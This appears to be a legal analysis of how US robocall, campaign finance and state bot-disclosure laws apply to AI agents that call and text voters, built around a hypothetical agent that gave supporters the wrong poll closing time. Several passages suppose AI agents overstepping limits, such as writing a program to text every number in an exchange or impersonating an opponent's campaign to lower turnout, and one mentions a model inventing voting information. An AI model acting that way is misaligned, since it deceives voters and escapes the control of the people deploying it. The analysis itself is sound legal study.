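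Joe Shields, a consumer, has petitioned the FCC to declare that a peer-to-peer system is an autodialer if it uses a "perfunctory human being" only to press a button and send thousands of texts an hour. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) invited comments on this request together with Club for Growth's. It is difficult to see how Shields can succeed under *Duguid*, because showing that the human is a formality proves that the system is automatic, but not that it generates numbers.

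Level four could create an exception. Suppose an agent runs out of listed supporters and writes a short program to text every possible number in a local exchange. It would be generating numbers in sequence, which Congress wanted to stop in 1991, and each text would need consent. A plaintiff might also argue that any agent able to write such a program has the "capacity" to generate numbers, whether or not it ever does. But a federal appeals court rejected a similarly broad reading in 2018 because it would have classified every smartphone as an autodialer.

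The usual limits on unwanted sales messages don't help much either. The national do-not-call registry covers sales calls but not political ones, and the federal right to withdraw consent has little force where the sender never needed consent. For texts, mobile carriers may protect voters better than the TCPA does. Their own rules require senders to honour STOP requests, and political texters generally comply because carriers can cut off those who don't.

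In August 2024 the FCC proposed a definition of "AI-generated call" that would have explicitly included texts, including those written with large language models. The proposal would have required callers to tell people when their consent covered AI-generated messages. In comments to the FCC, the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2024) called the plan overly broad and said it would burden campaigns. Voters would have learned that a machine was texting them, but the rule would not have made the list-based systems in *Duguid* autodialers.

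### Courts no longer have to follow the FCC

Much of this law comes from the FCC's reading of a few words in the TCPA. Until *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), many trial courts believed they had to accept those readings. While that case, about unsolicited faxes, was in progress, the FCC decided that the TCPA's fax rule doesn't cover faxes received through an online service, and the lower courts treated the decision as binding. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that a trial court in a private lawsuit must interpret the statute for itself. The trial court should give the FCC's view appropriate respect but may disagree.

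The New Hampshire court relied on both the DISH ruling and the 2015 test in March 2025, three months before *McLaughlin*. Another court could now reject either, but some FCC interpretations are more vulnerable than others. The ruling on AI voices is fairly safe, because a judge would probably agree that a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. Vicarious liability is safe too, since it rests on general agency law, which courts apply without relying on the FCC. The part of the 2015 test that makes a platform the caller because it was "so involved" looks more vulnerable. A vendor could argue that "make" and "initiate" refer to placing a call, and that the FCC stretched them to cover companies that only supply the tools.

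The rule that a text is a "call" rests partly on the FCC's interpretation. Congress passed the TCPA before anyone had sent a text message, and when the FCC proposed the AI definition in 2024, it traced the rule to its own 2003 order. In *Duguid* the Supreme Court assumed the point without deciding it. Since *McLaughlin*, trial judges have ruled both ways on whether texts are "telephone calls" under the TCPA's do-not-call provision.

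*McLaughlin* matters less where Congress gave the FCC power to change the rules. The TCPA explicitly lets the FCC exempt calls to cellphones that aren't charged to the person called, subject to any conditions the FCC thinks necessary to protect privacy. Club for Growth asked the FCC to use this power.

### The Club for Growth petition

On 31 August 2026, Club for Growth asked the FCC to drop the consent requirement for artificial and prerecorded voices in political, noncommercial calls to cellphones. The exemption would be open to every political caller, under the conditions that already apply to landlines, including a limit of three calls in 30 days and an automated opt-out. The group said it wanted to use AI calling tools to reach voters before the midterm elections, in more languages than it could otherwise manage, and that it expected better polling.

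In its petition, Club for Growth argues mainly for consistency. Unsolicited political robocalls to landlines are already lawful, and the FCC has exempted some calls to cellphones about package deliveries and bank accounts. Club for Growth says political speech deserves at least the same treatment. Schenck (2026), in *AI-generated political robocalls could flood your phone if FCC green-lights petition*, reports that the petition also appeals to "the beneficial use of AI" and the Trump administration's goals.

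The landline comparison is somewhat persuasive, since it's odd for the same recording to be legal on a landline but not on a cellphone. The delivery comparison is weaker because a person waiting for a package has ordered something and usually wants to know when it will arrive, while a voter hasn't asked for anything. The constitutional argument has also done poorly in court. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants who wanted to make automated calls to cellphones challenged the ban as a violation of free speech. The Supreme Court struck down an exception for calls about debts to the government but left the rest of the ban in place, so the consultants still couldn't make their calls.

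Opponents predict more calls and more falsehoods. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, warned of "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Swenson that granting the request would weaken a major deterrent close to an election, although some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice said an AI system could make false promises about a candidate during a live conversation.

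In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026), the NCLC argued that the proposed three-call limit means little because so many committees and nonprofits could each use it. If 20 groups took an interest in one race, a voter could lawfully get 60 calls in the last month. The petition would also give callers up to 10 days to act on a request to stop, so a voter who asked on 24 October 2026 might have kept getting calls until election day, 3 November. On 30 October, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) added that there is no workable definition of a "political" call.

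Comments closed on 19 October. That day, Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, urged the FCC to refuse the petition (Common Dreams, *The Risk Here Is Severe*, 2026), and an FCC spokesperson told Reuters that there were "zero plans" to act. Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026), which relays that remark, found no order in the FCC's docket on 28 October. The consent rule was therefore almost certainly still in force on election day. But the FCC hadn't rejected the petition either, and the request isn't limited to 2026.

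A grant would do little to encourage accuracy. An agent that gave thousands of cellphone users the wrong closing time would be as lawful under the TCPA as one that gave the right time, provided it called each user no more than three times and let them opt out.

### Should carriers check who their customers are?

The FCC has been stricter about the companies that put calls onto the network. Since 2021 most carriers have had to use STIR/SHAKEN, a system that attaches a digital signature to each call. The highest grade of signature, an A, means the carrier vouches for the customer's right to use the number on the caller ID, but it doesn't guarantee that the call is lawful.

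Some evidence suggests that the person answering learns very little from an A. In comments to the FCC, NCLC (2026) cited data showing that 89.4% of calls from the ten most prolific sources of robocalls carried an A in September 2025. It also cited a finding by YouMail, a company that sells call blocking, that 48% of unlawful calls carried one. These numbers show that a valid signature is no reason to trust a call, but the carriers didn't necessarily lie, since an unlawful caller can own its number.

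In October 2025 the FCC (2025) proposed giving consumers more accurate information about who is calling. On 30 April 2026 it proposed stronger "know your customer" checks. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, Carr (2026) complained that some carriers were not doing enough to vet their customers. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2026), the proposal covers what information a carrier must collect before a customer can make calls, how it should verify that information and what the penalties should be if it doesn't. Telephone companies urged caution, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026). Responsible Enterprises Against Consumer Harassment, a group of callers, wants the FCC to limit or ban call blocking by carriers.

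Customer checks would make it easier to find out who placed a call, which would matter most with someone like the volunteer in the polling-hours case, whom no campaign knows. But the committee in the main version is a real organisation with genuine papers, so it would pass any such check before its agent said anything false.

### The bill for the polling-hours case

The agent in the polling-hours case phoned 1,000 voters and texted 4,000. Suppose 900 of the calls went to cellphones and 100 to landlines, and none of these voters had consented.

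| Messages | Is consent required? | Damages at $500 each | If trebled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 calls to cellphones | Yes | $450,000 | $1,350,000 |
| 100 calls to landlines, with a proper opt-out | No | $0 | $0 |
| 4,000 texts to numbers on a list | No | $0 | $0 |

If the agent failed to offer the automated opt-out, the landline calls would lose their exemption and add $50,000 in damages, or $150,000 if trebled. If the system had counted as an autodialer, the 4,000 texts would have cost $2 million, or $6 million if trebled.

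Four-fifths of the people who got the wrong time would therefore have no claim under the TCPA. The others might, but only because of how the message reached them. The agent chose whether to call or text each voter. Its choice to phone 900 cellphones created the whole $450,000 liability, which would have been the same if the closing time had been correct. The committee's best protection would have been a setting that stopped the agent from phoning anyone without a record of consent. Either the vendor or the committee could have insisted on this setting, which wouldn't require any judgement about what the agent says.

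Since many of the recipients were the committee's own supporters, some had probably given it their numbers. Each of them would reduce the total damages by $500. This could also make a class action harder, because a court might have to check voter by voter who had consented.

The vendor is the most likely defendant because its system physically placed the calls. The vendor also chose whom to call, through its software, which strengthens the case under the 2015 test. The committee is probably vicariously liable as well, because it hired the vendor to contact voters for it, supplied the list and could have stopped the agent. Ratification adds little to the case against the committee, which gained nothing from the calls and learned about them only afterwards, from angry supporters. The carrier and the developer are probably not liable, because the carrier had no warning and the developer was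 too far removed from the dialling.

Whether a court triples the damages would depend on what the vendor and committee knew about consent. Courts disagree about how much a defendant must know, and some treat a deliberate call as "willful" even if the caller didn't realise it was unlawful. A vendor that built and sold a tool for phoning voters would have trouble arguing that its calls were accidental. The committee has a better argument if it never knew that the agent could use the telephone.

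The volunteer's case is legally simpler, but it leaves the voters worse off. She set up the program, connected it to the calling service and started it, so she made the calls. She wasn't acting on anyone's behalf, so no committee shares her liability unless one later endorses what she did. The calling service might be liable if it knew she was phoning people without consent, but she was a new customer who made one burst of calls on one day. The 900 voters she phoned on their cellphones could win $450,000 from her but collect almost none of it.

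## Campaign finance law: who must sign and report a message

Liability under the TCPA depends mainly on who placed a call, but under federal campaign finance law it matters more who paid for a message and whether a candidate approved it. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the Federal Election Campaign Act (FECA), a 1970s law that limits contributions to candidates, makes political committees report their spending, and requires many political messages to name their sponsor. None of these duties depends on who wrote the message, so a campaign that replaces its copywriter with a language model still has the same obligations.

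FECA covers only federal elections. It would have applied to the AI caller Ashley, whose client was running for Congress, but not to the Convos assistant in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race. For the polling-hours case, we assume the committee has registered with the FEC and supports candidates for Congress.

### "Paid for by"

A disclaimer, as the FEC uses the word, identifies who paid for a communication and, where relevant, whether a candidate authorised it. The statute behind it is 52 U.S.C. 30120. The detailed rule is 11 CFR 110.11, which appears in the government's online edition of federal regulations as the eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*. The wording depends on the payer:

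- If a candidate's committee paid, the disclaimer names that committee.
- If someone else paid and a candidate authorised the message, it names the payer and states that the candidate authorised it.
- If no candidate authorised the message, it states this and gives the payer's full name and a street address, telephone number or web address.

A political committee must put a disclaimer on every "public communication", whatever the subject. It also needs one on its public websites and on any batch of more than 500 substantially similar emails. Anyone else, including a company or private person, needs a disclaimer only on certain broadcast ads and on public communications that expressly urge people to elect or defeat a particular candidate or that ask for contributions.

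Under the rule, whoever pays to place an internet ad must include the disclaimer, "regardless of whether that person originally created, produced, or distributed" it, so a campaign couldn't excuse a missing disclaimer by pointing out that software wrote the ad. On radio and television, an outside group must also announce that it "is responsible for the content of this advertising". This is the closest the rule comes to holding a payer responsible for a message's content, but the requirement doesn't apply to phone calls or texts, or make a false ad unlawful.

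The FEC has treated intermediaries similarly. When it approved political donations by text message in 2012, it made the committees, not the wireless companies, responsible for checking that donors were eligible, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Approves Text Message Political Contributions Again* (2012).

### Is a text message a public communication?

The eCFR's *Scope and Definitions* lists the kinds of public communication: broadcasts, newspapers, magazines, outdoor advertising, mass mailings, telephone banks and "any other form of general public political advertising". It excludes internet communications unless someone pays to place or promote them on another person's website, device, application or advertising platform. Phone calls qualify if there are more than 500 similar ones within 30 days. Neither this definition nor the list of public communications in *Advertising and disclaimers*,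 the FEC's guide for committees, mentions text messages.

There is a reasonable case that the disclaimer requirement covers text messages. In 2002 Congress extended the requirement to "any communication" that a political committee makes through any type of general public political advertising, as the FEC explained when it rewrote its rule that year. A text to a million voters looks like advertising to the general public. Elsewhere in its regulations, the FEC treats texting as a way of contacting voters by telephone. Its definition of get-out-the-vote activity covers telling people "times when polling places are open" by prerecorded calls, phone banks or "messaging such as SMS and MMS". This describes the messages in the polling-hours case almost exactly, although the definition concerns how party committees pay for such work and doesn't itself require a disclaimer. The definition also lists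 texts separately from phone banks, which suggests that a text isn't a phone-bank call.

The main argument against including texts is the internet exclusion. A texting platform typically sends its messages to the telephone network over the internet, and some senders have relied on the internet more heavily. The anonymous texts urging President Obama's defeat that voters received just before the 2012 election were technically emails addressed to phone numbers, according to Roll Call's *Complaint Filed With FEC for Text Messaging in 2012 Election* (2013). The FEC describes paid promotion as a payment to the website, device or platform that carries the message. That sounds like buying advertising space, which voters don't sell on their phones. So a campaign that pays a vendor to text voters probably isn't paying for promotion in this sense, even though the texts appear on other people's devices.

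The disclaimer rule exempts pens, bumper stickers and similar small items that have no convenient room for a disclaimer. In a 2002 advisory opinion, the FEC applied this exemption to texts, which could then hold only 160 characters. One of the sample disclaimers in the FEC's guide, for the fictional Court Jesters Union PAC, takes up 122 characters, about three-quarters of such a text. Length is less of an obstacle now, because phones join long texts together and an AI agent that can keep up a conversation for ten messages can use one to name its sponsor. The consultants' association AAPC (2025) still argues that lengthy disclaimers make short political texts impractical.

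People who receive an anonymous text can file a complaint, but they have to guess whom to accuse. A 2018 complaint blamed David Richardson's congressional campaign for a text about his rival, Donna Shalala, that voters in a Florida primary received without a disclaimer. The campaign replied that the complaint's only evidence was who followed a Facebook page linked in the text. The FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* records that the campaign also denied creating or sending the text. In June 2021, almost three years after the complaint, the commissioners voted 6–0 that there was no reason to believe the campaign had broken the rule, according to the FEC's *MUR #7478*.

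In the polling-hours case, the committee's 1,000 phone calls probably needed a disclaimer, while its 4,000 texts may not have. The TCPA also treats the calls more strictly than the texts, but for unrelated reasons.

### When are 500 AI conversations alike?

The calls count as a telephone bank only if more than 500 of them are "of an identical or substantially similar nature". Under 11 CFR 100.28, this includes communications with "substantially the same template or language" that differ in "non-material respects", such as the recipient's name, occupation or location. The FEC defines a mass mailing the same way. The email rule uses the phrase "substantially similar" without defining it, but the FEC would presumably give it the same meaning.

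The definition works well for form letters with a few blanks to fill in and for a level-two agent that opens every call with the same sentence. It is harder to apply when an agent composes each conversation from scratch.

A vendor could argue that such conversations have no template and little common language. If one voter hears about school funding and another about insulin prices, the difference is material. The FEC's examples are details that a sender inserts into a fixed text, whereas an agent may build the entire message around them. Toskr, which ran a texting service called Relay, made a related argument to California's campaign regulator, the FPPC, in 2019. It said that every exchange on Relay was one-on-one, while advertisements are "static and cannot facilitate any reply". But Toskr also stressed that volunteers did most of the talking, which an AI vendor can't claim, and FPPC staff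 said that each exchange began with a pre-set message.

The regulation also supports treating an agent's calls as substantially similar. The word "includes" introduces examples, not a complete list, so calls might be substantially similar even without a template. The calls must be similar in "nature", which is broader than similar in wording. An agent's standing instructions could arguably be the template, since they set the speaker, the purpose and the facts to be used. The FEC also expressly treats tailoring by occupation and location as immaterial, and much of an agent's personalisation may be of that kind.

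David Kloiber's AI-written letters in Kentucky would probably count as a mass mailing even if no two of them shared a paragraph. The tens of thousands of letters covered only a handful of bills, so well over 500 people must have received a letter about the same bill. The passages on nursing and Euripides make individual letters different, but the regulation treats a difference of occupation as immaterial.

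This broader reading seems right for messages that an agent sends unprompted, because voters have the same reason to know who is paying however the agent words its pitch. It is less convincing for the tenth reply in a conversation whose subject the voter chose, though she should already have seen a disclaimer in the opening message. The narrower reading would also make it easy for campaigns to avoid disclaimers by tailoring their messages more closely. If an agent held 10,000 conversations spread evenly over 25 subjects, there would be only 400 on each, and none of the subjects would reach the threshold if the FEC counted by subject.

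The polling-hours calls are an easier case because all 1,000 reminded a supporter to vote and said the polls closed at 9 p.m. If the agent left out the disclaimer, the committee broke the rule, and would have done so even if the closing time had been correct. A proper disclaimer would have told voters who arrived too late whom to complain to.

### What spending reports leave out

FECA also requires committees to itemise payments to anyone who receives more than $200 from them over the reporting year or election cycle, with the recipient's name and address and the date, amount and purpose of each payment. Some AI purchases appear in these reports. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs* (2026) found that a committee supporting Melissa Chaudhry, a congressional candidate in Washington state, had paid OpenAI $220.70, and that Colin Allred's Senate campaign in Texas had paid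 the transcription company Otter.ai $191.88. In state-level data, a pro-gambling group called Texas Defense PAC reported paying Anthropic $2,614.

These are payments made directly to AI companies. A campaign that rents an outreach agent from a vendor pays the vendor, and may report the purpose as "text messaging" or "digital consulting". The vendor then pays the developer. In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC allowed a committee to report its payments to a consultant without listing the consultant's suppliers, so the developer usually does not appear in the campaign's reports. A campaign that paid a vendor $100,000 for conversations with voters may therefore not be identifiable as an AI user, even though one that bought a chatbot subscription to edit press releases may be.

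The reports also don't show how many messages an agent sent, what instructions it had, or whether anyone read its output. In the polling-hours case, an investigator would still find the vendor's name and address in the reports, and the vendor has the logs.

### Who is a candidate's "agent"?

Outside groups may spend as much as they like on elections if they act independently of candidates. But FECA treats spending as a contribution if it is made "in cooperation, consultation, or concert" with a candidate, the candidate's committees "or their agents", as the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) emphasises in a lawsuit against the FEC. The law limits contributions to candidates and bars super PACs, which raise unlimited sums for independent spending, from making any.

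11 CFR 109.3 defines an agent as a person with actual authority, express or implied, to do certain things for a candidate, such as asking someone to produce a communication or taking a material part in decisions about its content, audience or timing. "Person" covers individuals and organisations, so an AI agent can't be a candidate's agent, just as it can't be anyone's agent under the TCPA. Unlike agency under the TCPA, the FEC's definition excludes people who merely appear to have a candidate's authority. A vendor can qualify, and a campaign that lets a vendor decide whom to contact, when and in what words has given it much of the authority the definition describes.

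Suppose a campaign's level-four agent writes to an outside group and suggests which neighbourhoods to text, without a person having made the suggestion. The FEC would probably attribute the suggestion to the campaign, as it would an automatic email, and wouldn't need to call the software an agent in the legal sense. The campaign might argue that a "request or suggestion" has to come from somebody who meant to make one. The FEC doesn't seem to have decided such a case.

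A shared vendor is more likely to cause problems. Under the FEC's rules, coordination can occur, even without the candidate's knowledge, when a vendor has worked for a candidate in the previous 120 days and uses what it learned about the candidate's plans to produce an outside group's communication. A vendor whose software learns from all its clients' conversations could pass information between them without any employee noticing. The FEC protects firms that keep a firewall between the staff serving different clients, but a vendor of AI agents would also need to separate the clients' data.

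Coordination matters less for messages that aren't public communications. In 2024 the FEC voted 4–2 to let Texas Majority PAC, a state committee, work with federal candidates on paid door-to-door canvassing. The majority reasoned partly that canvassing is not general public political advertising. Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) calls the conclusion "baffling" and argues that it contradicts a federal court decision. The group also criticises an FEC opinion that allowed campaigns to coordinate with super PACs on texts asking for donations. A super PAC might use these decisions to argue that AI text conversations are a kind of canvassing and that it may therefore plan them with the candidate. It would struggle to argue this for phone calls, because telephone banks are listed as public communications.

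On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down FECA's limits on how much political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, so a party could now pay for a candidate's AI outreach without a cap.

### The volunteer and the internet exemption

The volunteer in the variant of the polling-hours case works alone and without pay. Under 11 CFR 100.94 and 100.155, when people campaign online without pay, the value of their time and of the computers, software and internet services they use is neither a contribution nor an expenditure, even if they coordinate with a candidate. The FEC adopted this exemption in 2006, mainly with bloggers and people who forwarded political emails in mind.

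The exemption clearly covers her home computer and the open-source agent program, and it probably covers her access to the developer's model. It is less clear whether it covers the calls and texts, which start on the internet but arrive over the telephone network. The exemption doesn't cover payments for public communications, so it might not cover the fees for her 1,000 calls if the calls count as a telephone bank.

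In practice this would hardly affect her. At two or three cents a message, all 5,000 would cost $100 to $150, and an individual has to report independent expenditures only above $250 in a year. Only messages that expressly advocate a candidate's election or defeat count as independent expenditures, so a reminder to vote that names no candidate doesn't count. For the same reason, her calls wouldn't need a disclaimer, although the committee's identical calls would.

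An unpaid blogger in 2006 could reach only as many people as her spare time and readership allowed. With an agent, a person can contact thousands of strangers in an afternoon, and the FEC's exemption doesn't limit the number of messages. It would be hard to add a limit without also burdening people who simply write a lot online. The volunteer would have needed a disclaimer on the calls if her agent had urged voters to support a named candidate, but she didn't need one for giving them the wrong closing time. That seems a fairly sensible place to draw the line.

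### Impersonation and the 2024 interpretive rule

The only FECA rule on deception that bears directly on AI is 52 U.S.C. 30124, which bans "fraudulent misrepresentation". It has two main parts. Candidates and their employees or agents may not fraudulently pretend to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Nobody may fraudulently pretend to speak for a candidate or party to raise money.

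In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to clarify by regulation that the ban applies to deliberately deceptive AI content. In September 2024 the FEC declined to write a new regulation and instead issued an interpretive rule stating that the ban applies to AI as it does to any other means of misrepresentation. An interpretive rule explains how an agency reads existing law and creates no new duties. A court is free to disagree with that reading, as the Supreme Court's decision in *McLaughlin* illustrates with an FCC interpretation.

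The interpretive rule would clearly apply if a candidate's staff told an outreach agent to pose as the opponent's campaign. It would probably also cover a scammer whose chatbot solicited donations in a candidate's name. But it doesn't stop a candidate from offering a chatbot that answers in his own voice, because he isn't pretending to speak for anyone else. In the polling-hours case, the ban doesn't apply because the agent spoke for the committee that had hired it and nobody intended a fraud. The ban also wouldn't cover a deliberate lie about the closing time if the committee told it under its own name.

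Fraud could be harder to establish when the agent operates at level four. If the agent posed as the opponent's campaign on its own initiative to lower his turnout, the FEC would still have to find a person who acted fraudulently. A staff member who read the logs and let the messages continue could well be that person. A campaign that never read the logs would have a better defence, which creates an awkward incentive not to check.

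### Nineteen months without a quorum

For most of the 2026 election cycle, the FEC couldn't enforce any of these rules because it lacked a quorum. It has six seats, no more than three of them for one party, and needs four votes for nearly every important decision. It lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, after two Republican commissioners resigned and President Trump fired a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub. A third Republican, Trey Trainor, left five months later to run for Congress, and the two remaining members were both Democrats.

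*FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that without a quorum, the FEC continued to publish spending reports and flag missing data, but could not hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement actions. By December 2026 it had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. It also could not revise its guide to disclaimers after the Supreme Court's June decision. According to a banner on the guide's page, the FEC will update it once there is a quorum.

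A vendor unsure whether its AI agent's conversations were "substantially similar" would normally ask the FEC for an advisory opinion, but the FEC could not issue one while AI agents were spreading. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reports that two House members, Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, made a request to the FEC about AI in July 2026. The agency had no power to make a rule in response.

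The Justice Department can still prosecute knowing and willful violations of FECA, and people whose complaints the FEC ignores can go to court, though few voters would do so over an unsigned text. Under the five-year time limit, the FEC could act on a message from November 2026 as late as 2031.

New FEC rules on AI conversations are unlikely to come quickly. On 1 December 2026 a Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees to the commission, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on a party-line vote (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was expected to vote on them on 7 December. Their confirmation would give the FEC exactly four members, two from each party. Every major decision needs four votes, so any one member could block it. Between 2012 and 2022, when the FEC usually had more than four members, it completed only one substantive rulemaking,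 by Campaign Legal Center's count.

### Is nobody accountable?

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, think the existing system leaves a large gap. In 2023, when Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had reportedly begun using OpenAI's technology to answer voters' texts, they answered the title question of *Who's Accountable for AI Usage in Digital Campaign Ads?* with "Right now, no one". They pointed out that the FEC deals only with campaign finance, that the FCC had done little about political spam, and that the Federal Trade Commission's truth-in-advertising standards largely exempt political campaigns on free-speech grounds. They called the FEC's misrepresentation rule "very narrow". The 2024 interpretive rule confirmed that the misrepresentation rule covers AI but didn't broaden it.

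In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Matthew Shapanka, a lawyer at Covington, warns campaigns, vendors and developers about the risks of "outdated rules written for other problems" in a field with no federal AI rules.

The opposing view is that existing law already covers AI because it regulates the people who use AI. The FEC's interpretive rule is based on this view, and Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the FEC in 2024, opposed writing special rules for AI. There are good reasons for this position. A committee that pays for an AI conversation has to sign and report it on the same terms as a leaflet, and it can't shift these duties to a machine. A rule written for AI would also need a definition of AI, which might be out of date before the FEC finished its consultation. Schneier and Sanders themselves conclude that "behind every AI is a human who should be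 held accountable", and they would rather regulate misrepresentation, whatever means are used, than single out AI.

The two sides are partly talking about different duties. "No one" is the wrong answer to who must sign a federal committee's phone calls but, at least under FECA, close to the right answer to who must make sure the calls are true. In the polling-hours case, the committee could have met its obligations to the FEC by putting a proper disclaimer on every message, reporting all its payments to the vendor and avoiding contact with candidates, even though its supporters would still have arrived half an hour after the polls closed.

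## Bot disclosure and political advertising laws in US states, the EU and Brazil

A US federal disclaimer shows who paid for a message, but not whether a machine wrote it. Some US states, the European Union and Brazil have laws on disclosing the use of a machine, and North Dakota also punishes certain false statements in political texts and calls. Depending on the law, the person who uses the bot, the company that built it, or the campaign behind it is responsible, though a few laws don't specify who is.

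### California: intent to deceive

California's bot law, Business and Professions Code section 17941, has been in force since July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California only if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The user must also be trying to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote.

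California's bot law applies to whoever uses the bot. *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a "person" to include companies and associations, which covers a campaign and arguably a vendor that runs the agent for it. A user who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable, but the statute doesn't require everyone to disclose. If a campaign's agent calls itself Katie, lets voters take it for a volunteer, and describes the candidate's record accurately, the campaign has misled voters about who is writing but not about the content, so it probably hasn't broken the law.

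Texts and phone calls may fall outside California's bot disclosure statute. The Legislature defined a bot as an "automated online account", and "online" as appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application. That definition fits a fake social network profile much better than a telephone number that sends texts.

Enforcement is weak too. The law gives voters no right to sue, according to a 2019 summary on the legal site Mondaq, though regulators and plaintiffs might try to use California's unfair competition law. That law concerns business practices, so it would probably be easier to use against a vendor than against a campaign.

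*California AB 410* (2025) would have filled some of these gaps. It kept the existing offence and added a separate duty for anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously. An amended version, *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), would have let the state attorney general and local prosecutors seek $1,000 per violation. A Senate committee held the bill in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

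### North Dakota: voices but not texts

North Dakota passed two relevant laws in 2025, and both took effect on 1 August, according to State and Federal Communications' *North Dakota Legislature Adjourns Sine Die* (2025). *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) requires the label "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE" on political content that uses AI to "visually or audibly impersonate a human", but exempts content that uses AI solely to generate text. The exemption looks deliberate, because testimony from the North Dakota Secretary of State (2025) shows that the bill originally covered text.

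A texting agent needs no disclaimer in North Dakota, even if it sounds human. A phone agent probably does, because the law refers to impersonating "a human" rather than a particular person. The law requires that the political action itself "must state" the disclaimer but doesn't specify who must add it, so a prosecutor would have to decide whether to pursue the campaign, the vendor or both. The bill also sets no penalty of its own.

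The second law, *House Bill No. 1204* (2025), makes it a crime to publish a political advertisement containing an untrue, deceptive or misleading statement of fact, if the publisher knows it is false or acts "with reckless disregard for its truth or falsity". The offence already covered newspapers, broadcasts and leaflets. The original bill would have added only social media, but Coursey (2025) reported that Senator Sean Cleary proposed adding text messages and phone calls. The maximum punishment is about a year in jail and a $3,000 fine.

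This law exempts any "commercial medium that is not the source" of the advertisement, which should protect a carrier. A vendor might claim the same exemption, but it would have trouble if its own software generated a false statement that wasn't in the client's material.

The mental element is harder for a prosecutor to prove. A campaign that sees a wrong answer in its logs and leaves the agent running is arguably reckless. If nobody at the campaign has read the answer, the prosecutor would have to argue that letting a language model answer questions unchecked is itself reckless disregard for the truth. A court might accept that argument if the vendor had warned the campaign that the model could invent voting information, but it stretches the meaning of "reckless disregard", which normally describes a person's attitude to a particular claim.

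### The first-message rule is in New Jersey

Neither North Dakota's nor California's bot statute requires campaigns to tell recipients in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, although Javaid reported in July 2026 that campaigns in both states must do so. California's statute has no rule on timing and punishes only deceptive use, while North Dakota's exempts AI-written text. A campaign that texts voters in either state can therefore hide its chatbot almost as freely as one in a state without a bot law.

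Javaid also reported that New Jersey campaigns "may soon" have to disclose AI when giving voters election information, referring to a pending bill. But New Jersey already has the kind of rule that Javaid attributed to the other two states. *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019), which the governor approved in January 2020, forbids using an online bot to solicit support for a candidate, party or ballot question unless the user discloses the bot "at the outset".

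The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that Andrew Zwicker, the sponsor of New Jersey's law, modelled his proposal on California's. But the version that passed doesn't require intent to deceive. If the bot Katie asks a New Jersey voter to support its candidate without disclosing that it is a bot, whoever uses it has broken the law, even if everything it says about the candidate is true.

The penalty is $2,500 for a first offence, $5,000 for a second and $10,000 for each one after that, and the attorney general can ask a court to stop the messages. The statute doesn't specify whether each message is a separate offence. Sending 5,000 undisclosed messages would cost almost $50 million if each one counts, but $2,500 if the whole campaign is one offence. Courts would probably resist the larger figure for an honest mistake, but the range makes it hard for a vendor to estimate its liability.

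New Jersey's law also applies only "online", though it defines that term to include software on a mobile device. A prosecutor could argue that the law covers text messages because they appear in a phone's messaging application. The vendor would answer that the law is about public-facing services, and that a private text thread isn't one. The prosecutor's argument would be harder to make for an ordinary phone call.

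The pending bill, A4729, would avoid much of this uncertainty. According to the law firm O'Toole Scrivo's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026), chatbots would have to disclose that they use generative AI before giving voters election-related information, such as polling locations and hours, or information about a candidate's record or policies. The penalty would be $6,000 for a first offence and $12,000 for later ones.

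The firm describes the duty to disclose as falling on the chatbot. A chatbot can't pay $6,000, so a court would still have to choose between the company that built it and the campaign that deployed it. The bill went to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 11 May 2026, the latest step listed in LegiList's *A 4729* (2026).

### What courts have struck down

Many states have passed separate laws on deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images, recordings or videos of people. These laws have done badly in court. In the leading case, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), federal judge John Mendez struck down California's AB 2839. The law banned certain "materially deceptive" audio and visual media about candidates, election officials and voting equipment, and let anyone who received such media sue for damages.

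Mendez had already blocked most of the law in October 2024, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Associated Press, 2024). In his final ruling he found that the law treated speech differently according to its content, viewpoint and speaker. For example, it punished a fake that might harm a candidate but not one that might help. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a state to use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but held that California could have served it by less restrictive means. He also found the law too vague.

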